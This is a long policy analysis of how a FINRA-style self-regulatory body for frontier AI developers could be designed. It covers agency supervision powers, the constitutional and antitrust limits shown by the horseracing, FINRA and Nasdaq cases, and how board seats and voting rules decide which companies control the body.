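An agency that approves an industry body's rules has little control over them if it has few grounds for refusing. Under the original horseracing law, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was bad policy. When people objected to the horseracing authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the authority's views. Duncan (2026) recounts this in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

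An agency that can also amend rules does not have to take or leave what the private body sends. The SEC rarely edits an SRO's rules, and it probably doesn't need to, since FINRA has little reason to propose a rule that the SEC would rewrite. FERC has a weaker tool. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter and set a date, but if the draft is poor, it can only send the draft back. (NERC's standards are also slow to arrive, mostly because of how its members vote.)

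*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would combine the two approaches. The supervisor could request a rule on a given topic by a statutory deadline and impose its own rule if the SRO did not respond adequately. Without this power, Thomas argues, the SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. An AI supervisor would probably need this power more than any other, because doing nothing is the easiest way for members to get what they want.

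The threat works only if the agency is able to write the rule. That counts against the SEC, which Thomas thinks lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Thomas would instead build a new supervisory agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a model-testing group in the Commerce Department. The agency would take over CAISI's testing of frontier models, and the rest of CAISI's work would stay with the standards institute that houses it.

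Appeals protect a member from unfair punishment, but they do nothing for the public when the private body is too lenient, because there is no decision to appeal if the body never brings a case. To correct leniency, an agency has to be able to investigate and punish firms itself. The SEC and FERC can do this, but the FTC cannot under the horseracing law, which mattered a great deal in court.

The power to approve the budget lets a supervisor stop a board from quietly underfunding its enforcement staff. The supervisor could also use that power to underfund them itself, so Thomas would have the statute set a minimum and a maximum for the industry's payments.

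Withdrawing the mandate is the harshest step, and it is hard to threaten when no replacement exists. If the SEC revoked FINRA's registration, it would have to take over supervision of more than 3,000 brokerage firms at once. Removing a director is easier because the body keeps working. California will not have this problem if several IVOs apply, since the state could end one designation and developers could hire another IVO.

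For a single national body, an expiry date would help. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public-affairs firm, proposes one in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Any compulsory scheme would end after five years unless lawmakers voted to renew it. The body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories. But the companies could wait out a regulator they disliked, or lobby against its renewal.

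Thomas adds control of the membership threshold, a power the table leaves out. Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies pay for the rules and which vote on them, so existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Thomas gives this job to the supervisor, with the SRO as an adviser. Google's plan would let the FARO write the definition, which seems a mistake.

### The constitutional argument

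The legal case against an unsupervised private regulator has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives the power to make federal law to Congress and the power to carry it out to the President.
2. Private people hold neither power, so they cannot bind an unwilling firm under federal law on their own authority.
3. An agency may still take help and advice from private people, as long as the agency makes the decision.
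4. A private body may therefore write or enforce binding rules only if it is subordinate to an agency that watches its work and can overrule it.

Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine. Much of it comes from two disputes over coal. In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power over businesses to private people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of the businesses.

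Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the commission set the prices and the producers worked under its authority.

The Court returned to the subject in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and it produced the projections used to set the charges that phone companies pay. According to Duncan, the Court upheld this arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The company also made no policy and was, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic".

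An AI regulator would do far more than arithmetic, because it would decide which tests a model must pass and whether a company had cheated on them. Judges mostly accept the four steps but disagree about what makes a body subordinate to the agency. The agency might have to approve each important act beforehand, or it might only need the power to step in.

### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has faced litigation over the legal limits of delegation for most of its existence. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that its power to write rules was unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, borrowing from the law that governs FINRA. *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three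 appeals courts that have considered the amended provision have upheld it. Congress made the change in one sentence, and the drafters of an AI statute could include the same sentence from the start.

The horse owners also complained that a bad rule could take effect before the FTC changed it. Duncan answered that the FTC has 60 days to review each proposal and could postpone a rule's start date, but left any actual case of this kind to be decided later. This matters for AI because speed is the main attraction of an SRO. In April 2026, Thomas suggested that updates to testing benchmarks could take effect immediately and the agency could suspend them later. By July, Thomas wanted the supervisor to approve all new rules, which is legally safer but would make benchmarks wait for an official's approval.

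Enforcement has proved much harder. The authority and its contractor can investigate a trainer, demand records, search a barn, bring charges and impose a fine without asking the FTC. The trainer can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime. In one case that Duncan describes, investigators searched a trailer where a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance. The authority fined the vet $5,000 and banned them from practice for 14 months. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

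On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held these enforcement powers unconstitutional. Judge Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later. In that city, the club would clearly be enforcing the speed limit. Later review also does not cover people who settle, and the FTC has no role when the authority sues for an injunction.

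The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, disagrees, and upheld the law for a second time in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority "yields to FTC supervision" and lacks the final say over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In its earlier decision, the court had reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over rules to control enforcement too, for example by requiring the authority to get the agency's approval before suing.

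Duncan replies that Congress gave those powers to the authority by statute, and an agency cannot use a rule to rewrite a statute. This seems right about lawsuits, where the law names the authority and leaves out the FTC. It is less convincing about searches and subpoenas, since an agency that can dictate how the authority conducts every search has a good deal of control over searches. But the FTC has not had to use that control, so the disagreement is about whether a power counts as supervision when it has not been used.

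Duncan also explains why FINRA might survive where the horseracing authority did not. The SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. The FTC can do none of this, and only the horseracing authority's own board can remove a director. Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, but the comparison gives the drafters of an AI law a useful list of powers to include.

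The dispute remains unresolved. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the authority still operates in Texas. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (docket, *Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026). The federal government responded on 28 August. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, terms a lawyer would use for a subordinate body. The Eighth Circuit, which sided with the authority in 2024, has to decide its case again.

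An AI statute could satisfy both courts fairly easily. The horseracing authority had issued 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, and an agency could hardly approve every one beforehand. An AI body with a dozen members might bring only a few serious cases a year, so its supervising agency could approve each contested subpoena, and each penalty before it took effect.

### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

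Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, sued FINRA in October 2022. While the suit was pending, FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had violated an order to stop certain conduct. Alpine could ask the SEC to review an expulsion, but the expulsion would take effect before the review. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Alpine argued that if FINRA was private, it was regulating without government oversight, and if it was part of the government, its officials held their posts unlawfully because they had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

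In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington granted Alpine a narrow injunction. All three judges agreed that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court was predicting who would win, so it did not settle the constitutional questions. FINRA changed its rules afterwards.

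Judge Beryl Howell then dismissed the rest of Alpine's case in the trial court on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts, and on the appointments argument she held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that the remaining count, about the right to a jury trial, would have to go straight to an appeals court.

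The Trump administration opposed Alpine's request for Supreme Court review, but only on the ground that it was too early in the case to decide large questions. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the administration did not defend FINRA's structure. Its opposition to review is therefore limited evidence that it supports FINRA.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to expelling a broker is keeping a model off the market. Under Hassabis's plan, once the tests became compulsory, a failed test would do this immediately, as FINRA's expulsion would have done to Alpine's business, and a court that followed the 2024 ruling might object. But if the company could release the model while it waited for the agency to review the result, the test would protect nobody. A statute could address both problems by requiring the agency to confirm or reverse a failed test within, say, ten days, and keeping the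 model off the market until then. The agency would need enough staff to understand the test.

### Two objections to an AI version

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that no such fix would help, because FINRA is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief making this argument in another case against the SEC. The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint the officers who exercise federal power, and the Senate must confirm the most senior ones. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in this way. Morgan concludes that presidential power can't be handed to a private body, whether it oversees AI or brokers.

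Courts have so far rejected this argument by treating the bodies as private. Howell did so for FINRA. The Fifth Circuit did so for the horseracing authority because the government neither created it nor appoints its directors, though the court still struck down the authority's enforcement powers. But the more a supervisor does to keep a private body subordinate, the more the body looks like part of the government. If Congress set up an AI regulator by statute and gave an agency permanent authority to choose most of its board, a court might well call it a government body and apply the Appointments Clause.

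An AI body could satisfy the clause openly if a federal agency appointed its members, as the SEC does for the accounting oversight board described earlier. The Supreme Court accepted the SEC's appointments in 2010, although it struck down the limits on removing board members. This arrangement would answer Morgan, but the AI body's members would then be federal officers, and the industry would lose its seats. The companies' plans include industry seats, so their lawyers will presumably prefer to argue that the body is private.

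Frazier's commentary for the Cato Institute, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), makes a more practical argument. A private regulator that can block a model's release needs close federal supervision to be constitutional, but supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delay that the private regulator was supposed to avoid. On this view, an AI version of FINRA would either break the law or gradually turn into a federal agency. In the abstract of a longer paper, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier calls the case for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete.

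Frazier would have private bodies specialize in particular risks, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. The private bodies would write tests, run them and audit companies. Decisions to compel disclosure, impose a penalty or stop a release would either be made by a federal agency or take effect only after a prompt independent review. Congress would decide in advance how long these reviews could take and whether a company could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

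Separating coercive decisions from the rest is a good idea and would solve much of the speed problem, because most of what an AI body would do is not coercive. The body could update a test every month with little procedure if failing the test only triggers an agency decision. Hoefer's slogan, "delegate expertise, not sovereignty", expresses almost the same conclusion.

Dividing the bodies by subject is harder to defend. The same general-purpose model may be able to help with both a cyberattack and a biological weapon, so its developer would face several regulators, each with its own tests and release dates. Frazier concedes that developers might shop among them for the most lenient. Thomas adds that committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome. If a few companies hold most of the expertise, staffing five regulators may also be much harder than staffing one.

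### When rivals agree to hold back

Under the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, competing AI companies generally may not agree to restrict what they sell, even if they all want to be careful. A shared method for testing models is probably legal, because each company can still decide what to do with the results. An agreement not to release models above a certain capability, or to wait six months before releasing them, is much more likely to be illegal, because it limits what customers can buy.

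Good intentions may not protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because that was a question for Congress. An AI company would be making a very similar argument if it said that competition was causing everyone to release models too early.

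Giving an industry group an official title does not remove the need for supervision either. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of its eight seats. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by active market participants can have immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and the mere possibility of supervision is not enough. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself.

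The dental ruling sets a stricter standard than the Sixth Circuit applied to the horseracing law, where it was enough that the FTC could step in. The ruling applies to states, so it would bind California if the state let AI developers run a board that restricted releases, which SB 813 does not do. Congress has more freedom because it can exempt a federal body from antitrust law.

Courts have also inferred antitrust exemptions for the securities industry, but only where the SEC actually supervised the conduct at issue. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a dealer sue the exchange for cutting off its wire connections to exchange members without explanation. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC supervised, from antitrust challenge.

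Release limits need this protection more than anything else in the AI plans. Hassabis wants the leading companies to be able to coordinate a slowdown, but doing so through a body without a federal supervisor, such as the planned Standards Authority, would be risky. If its three founders agreed there to delay their next models, a customer, a rival or the government could sue them.

Thomas proposes that Congress write an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. In the meantime, the President could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The companies would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. This is a plausible stopgap, but the companies' protection would depend on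 the administration that sponsors the agreement.

### Europe's limit

European law has a similar principle, known as the Meroni doctrine. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scrap metal scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the scheme's charges. In 1958 the European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion to make policy. In 2014 the court relaxed this limit somewhat for EU agencies with precisely limited powers.

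The EU's AI Act relies on private bodies for technical standards, and Thomas notes that most of their members come from industry. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the private bodies fail to produce standards. These powers give the EU much the same backstop that Thomas wants for the United States.

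### A supervisor that answers to the President

All of these legal limits push toward stronger supervision, which became more dangerous in June 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed the President to remove the heads of independent agencies at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, counts the Federal Reserve as the only agency still outside the President's control. An AI body must be subordinate to an agency, and the agency now answers to the President, so the AI body indirectly does too.

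According to Thomas, when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A president who wanted to favour one company could apply similar pressure through a supervisor, by quickly approving penalties against its rivals and delaying penalties against the favoured company.

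Thomas replies that independence should come from the SRO, because the President cannot fire the directors of a private non-profit. Directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The statute would let the supervisor edit the rules only on subjects within the SRO's remit. It would also require the supervisor to take public comments on its requests and give reasons for its decisions, and companies could go to court.

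The weak point of Thomas's design is that only the SRO's own board can remove a director, which the Fifth Circuit counted against the horseracing authority. The design might still survive a legal challenge because Thomas gives the supervisor powers that the FTC lacks, including the power to enforce the rules itself and to punish an SRO that fails to. It would be safer to also give the supervisor the SEC's power to remove a director for cause after a hearing. The official who decides would still serve at the President's pleasure, but a court could review the record.

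If companies come to dominate a board protected from removal, a new president cannot replace its members, and voters have no other way to change it. Thomas's argument therefore depends on the strength of the independent members, and an SRO with weak ones would be hard for either political party to repair.

Gadinis would avoid the problem by giving government much less to do. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a group of accounting bodies, and the SEC refused to recognize its standards until it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto who sits on the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

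This avoids the private nondelegation problem, since the board binds nobody until a government adopts its standards. But the arrangement works because governments require companies to follow the standards and have their accounts audited. An AI equivalent would still need someone with the power to punish developers that ignored its standards, and in the United States that would again be a federal official.

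### Whether rivals would police each other without a statute

If government supervision brings politics and lawsuits, AI companies might do better to regulate each other privately. The best precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced people, many of them from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the operators' chief executives, who want to avoid ranking last in front of their peers.

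In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO largely a success. He attributed this mainly to operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so a badly run plant threatened them all. Operators also share the cost of accidents, because federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if damages exceed a plant's own insurance. The bill could now exceed $150 million per reactor.

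Even so, INPO struggled when a company would not listen. For years it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. INPO took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

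AI companies share some of the conditions of INPO's members. There are few of them, their engineers understand each other's work, and a catastrophe at one would bring harsh rules for all. They seem to believe less strongly in a common fate, though, because no AI accident has yet done to the industry what Three Mile Island did to nuclear power.

AI companies lack the other conditions that nuclear operators had. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that recovered their costs through regulated prices, so they could share lessons and pay for repairs without losing customers to each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and Anthropic gave that competition as its reason for dropping a safety guarantee. No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident. AI companies also don't need a federal licence to operate, so if one ignored a private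 inspector's advice, the inspector would have no regulator like the NRC to back it up.

Thomas argues that AI companies would want their rivals scrutinized, because each rule costs some firms more than others and some firm always gains from enforcing it. That may be true of a self-regulatory organization that every company must join. In a voluntary one, a company that disliked its rivals' scrutiny could leave, and the remaining members would have to decide whether to keep following rules that it no longer followed.

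## Who sits on the board and who can outvote whom

When every company must belong to an industry-run regulator, the rules for its board determine which companies can block its actions. The best-documented failure of such a board occurred in the American stock market in the early 1990s.

### The Nasdaq dealers

The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer in a stock displayed a price at which it would buy and a slightly higher price at which it would sell. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. The average stock had 11 competing dealers, and that competition should have kept the spread narrow.

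Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined the prices that dealers displayed for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). Without odd eighths, the spread can't be less than 25 cents, so someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

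Other economists looked for explanations that did not involve collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best displayed price, so a dealer gains little by improving that price. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, built a model in which competition does not necessarily push spreads down to dealers' costs when prices move in fixed steps. Wide spreads alone are therefore weak evidence of collusion.

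Stocks whose quoting changed are better evidence. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. If higher costs had caused their wide spreads, the spreads should have stayed wide, but they fell immediately. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, found 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The dealers often switched within a day, and spreads changed dramatically when they did, though costs rarely change that fast.

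The SEC opened a formal inquiry in late 1994 and published its findings in 1996. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped phone calls and questioned traders, who described an unwritten convention. Dealers whose buying and selling prices for a stock were 75 cents or more apart were supposed to quote only in even eighths of a dollar. Of more than 1,900 American stocks on Nasdaq priced above $10, over 90% fitted the convention, and about 78% were in the even-eighths group. Dealers who narrowed the spread got harassing phone calls, and some competitors refused to trade with them. One trader remembered going along as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted."

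The same dealers also used Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and hidden from ordinary investors. On Instinet they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85% of their prices were better than the best price on Nasdaq. This difference is very hard to explain innocently, but it could have arisen without a secret meeting. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that.

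### What the dealers' regulator did

The NASD knew about the convention years before the economists did. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, attended by NASD staff, one member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. The committee decided this was an internal matter for a traders' association. In June 1992, a senior executive sent NASD management a memo that described the lack of odd-eighth quotes and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD still did not investigate. After the 1994 study, it publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding.

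Until April 1996 the NASD's by-laws guaranteed its member firms a majority on the board. They also gave seats to investors, insurers and companies that issued shares, but these governors could never win a vote by themselves. Committees held much of the real power. Market makers dominated the Trading Committee, which drafted trading rules. Committees of industry members decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged it. The convention came up in the Trading Committee in 1990 and in one of its subcommittees in 1992, and the SEC mentions no board vote on it either time. An outside majority on the board might have changed nothing if the committees had stayed the same.

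The leading dealers also used the NASD against smaller firms. They disliked brokerages that traded heavily through a system that automatically filled small orders at the dealers' displayed prices. The NASD made violations by these brokerages an enforcement priority, and a New York committee made up largely of people from dealer firms subjected similar applicants for membership to extra scrutiny and restrictions. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases for refusing to honour displayed prices against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

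The NASD settled with the SEC in 1996 without admitting or denying the findings. By then it had given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and moved regulation into a subsidiary whose board had equal numbers of industry and outside members. The settlement took away the industry committees' power to block cases and brought in professional hearing officers, although industry members still made up most of each hearing panel. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

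The case is strong evidence that a regulator can neglect its mandate when its members control the board and committees. It is much weaker evidence that an outside majority fixes the problem, because publicity, lawsuits and government investigations came before the new board took office. Dealers began narrowing some spreads in late May 1994, after newspapers reported the study and almost two years before the board changed. The share of Nasdaq stocks priced above $10 with dealer spreads under 75 cents rose from about 12% before the narrowing began to 22% by July 1995.

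The SEC also changed market rules to require dealers to show the public the better prices they offered elsewhere. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) still found evidence of anticompetitive practices after this change, and dealers who could post prices anonymously used odd price steps more often. The SEC oversaw the NASD throughout but had also failed to catch the problem early, and it acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

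### Three boards today

The table compares three current boards based on their bylaws and governing laws. Thomas gives the number of FINRA seats as of July 2026.

| | FINRA | NERC | Horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent trustees, plus the chief executive | 5 members from outside racing and 4 from the industry |
| Who counts as independent | Someone with no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO | Someone who does not work for or direct a member and has no direct financial interest in the board's decisions | Someone from outside the industry who also meets a conflict test covering racehorses, industry groups and family ties |
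| Who nominates | A board committee; firms can add candidates for elected seats by petition | A committee that includes trustees and members' representatives | A committee of seven independent people |
| Who elects | Firms elect some industry governors, grouped by firm size; the board appoints the public governors | A committee representing sectors that range from utilities to small customers | The board fills vacancies |
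| Term | Three years | Three years | Set by the authority's bylaws |
| Who outside the body can remove a member | The SEC, for cause and after a hearing | FERC has no express power | Nobody |

NERC's board has no industry seats, but the industry has a large say in choosing the trustees. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the body to be independent of the companies that own and run the grid, while giving stakeholders fair representation in choosing its directors. A trustee who expects to seek re-election has some reason to please those who elect the board. Members also have power through their votes on the standards.

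The horseracing law's conflict test bars every board member, including those in industry seats, from having a financial interest in the racehorses that the authority regulates or being an officer of an industry group. The industry seats therefore go to people who know racing but do not currently have these ties to it. None of the companies' plans proposes the AI equivalent, which would fill the industry seats with people who have built frontier models but no longer work for a developer or own shares in one.

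A majority of one or two can be lost if one or two members switch sides. If all 22 FINRA governors vote along group lines, the public side wins 12–10. If one public governor votes with the industry, the vote is tied and the motion fails. If two do, the industry wins.

FINRA may be about to give up its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026), a post on a small news blog, reported on 23 November that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. If the SEC agrees, brokerage firms will regain the control they lost after the Nasdaq case, and people who propose a "FINRA for AI" will have to specify whether they want a public or an industry majority.

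### Counting votes on a 13-seat AI board

Suppose 13 companies build frontier models, and three of them are much larger than the rest. Their regulator's board has 13 seats, and a rule needs seven votes to pass, however many members attend. The three large companies agree on everything.

If each company has a seat, the three have three votes. To pass a rule, they need the votes of four smaller companies, and to block one, they need four to vote against it or stay away. They may find these allies easily, because some smaller developers rent computing power from a larger one or have sold it shares. Thomas lists voting blocs based on cross-ownership among the dangers that independent governors should guard against. The public has no vote. If a safety rule would be expensive for all 13 companies, nobody on the board has a direct interest in passing it.

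Now suppose that the companies elect seven industry members and the other six members are independent. If votes are proportional to what each company pays toward the budget, the three could fill all seven seats and win every vote, which would give them more power than having one seat each. If each company has one vote, the three need four allies, as before, to be sure of filling all seven seats. FINRA handles this by letting small, medium and large firms elect their own governors. An AI board could similarly reserve seats for smaller developers.

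In the third arrangement, the companies elect five members and the other eight are independent. Even if the three large companies fill all five industry seats, they need the votes of two independent members to pass or block a rule.

| Board | Most votes the three companies can control alone | Other votes they need to pass or block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 company seats | 3 | 4 smaller companies |
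| 7 elected industry seats, 6 independent, votes weighted by payment | 7 | None |
| 5 elected industry seats, 8 independent, votes weighted by payment | 5 | 2 independent members |

The size of the independent majority matters because members get sick, resign or change their minds. With seven independent members and six from industry, one absent independent member is enough to stop a rule the industry opposes, while with eight and five it takes two absences. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, which on a 13-seat board means eight and five.

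A higher voting threshold can keep an independent majority from passing rules. On a board of eight independent and five industry members, a two-thirds requirement would mean nine votes, so the industry members could block a rule that every independent member supported. Companies could ask for this threshold by arguing that serious rules deserve broad support, and so regain the veto they gave up when seats were allocated. It therefore helps to check the voting threshold in a draft charter before the number of seats.

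### Appointments and the double majority

Under Thomas's design, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would then need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Thomas wants independent governors who have the industry's respect and do not owe their seats to either side.

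When one of the eight independent seats becomes vacant, seven independent and five industry members remain. If the whole board appoints the replacement with seven votes, the independent members can fill the seat themselves, but the industry members can appoint an ally with the support of only two independent members. A double majority, which requires a majority of each group, raises that number to four. But it also means that three industry members can block any candidate, so if large companies hold three industry seats, no independent member can join the board without their consent.

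This veto would be especially useful to companies that want the regulator to do nothing. If two independent members left, six would remain, one short of the seven votes needed to pass a rule. The industry members could then block any rule by refusing to fill the vacancies. Thomas's article does not address this deadlock. The simplest fix would be for departing governors to stay until their successors arrive. Alternatively, the nominating committee could fill any seat the board had left empty for, say, 90 days.

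The double majority also cannot choose the first independent governors, because there are no sitting ones to vote. Thomas would have Congress name them in the statute or set up a selection committee of industry, supervisor, civil-society and political representatives. This choice matters because the first independent governors would help choose their successors. The horseracing law left the membership of the first nominating committee to the authority's own founding documents, so whoever wrote those documents had great influence over the first board. The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have the same influence unless they let somebody else choose.

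Each founding company might want its own seat. Thomas accepts that such seats may be politically necessary for a while, but would have the statute require elections once membership passes a set number. A calendar date would be safer, because if the industry consolidated, membership might never reach that number and the founders would keep their seats indefinitely.

### Whether an independent majority is enough

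Independent members can only vote on what they know about, so a board briefed by staff who ignore or suppress problems may vote honestly and still make the wrong decision. By 1992 an industry committee, some of the NASD's staff and its executive management all knew about the Nasdaq convention, and none of them investigated it. Independent board members would have had to rely on those same people to learn about it. The NASD also tried to control research. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication by paying $1,000, and an internal memo explained that "poor results" might bring bad publicity.

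Research on ordinary companies suggests the same. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better than others. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where they could not. Profit is a poor measure of whether a regulator is neutral, so these studies are only indirect evidence. But information about frontier AI is clearly hard for outsiders to get.

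The remedy is to give the board its own sources of information. The 1996 settlement required the NASD to have a substantial internal audit staff that reported directly to the board and could open inquiries itself. Thomas proposes full-time technical staff, with pay benchmarked at roughly $1 million a year for a good engineer, and separate enforcement staff to run the tests and audits. Thomas would also have each developer designate safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that could report directly to the board. The officers might hesitate to report bad news because their employers would still pay them. Thomas suggests that the SRO license them, which would help a little because they could take the licence to another job.

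Definitions of independence also allow some former insiders to count as independent. According to Thomas, FINRA's industry governors must have a current or recent association with a firm, so someone who left the industry long enough ago can sit as a public governor with the same friends and assumptions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public members' conflicts change and move the board away from the public's priorities.

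A total ban on former insiders would be a mistake for AI because it would leave a technical board with very few candidates. Most of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the government's model-testing group, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A waiting period of two or three years and a ban on owning developers' shares would remove the clearest conflicts. It would also be reasonable to cap the number of independent members who have ever worked for a developer, so that former insiders could advise the rest without outvoting them.

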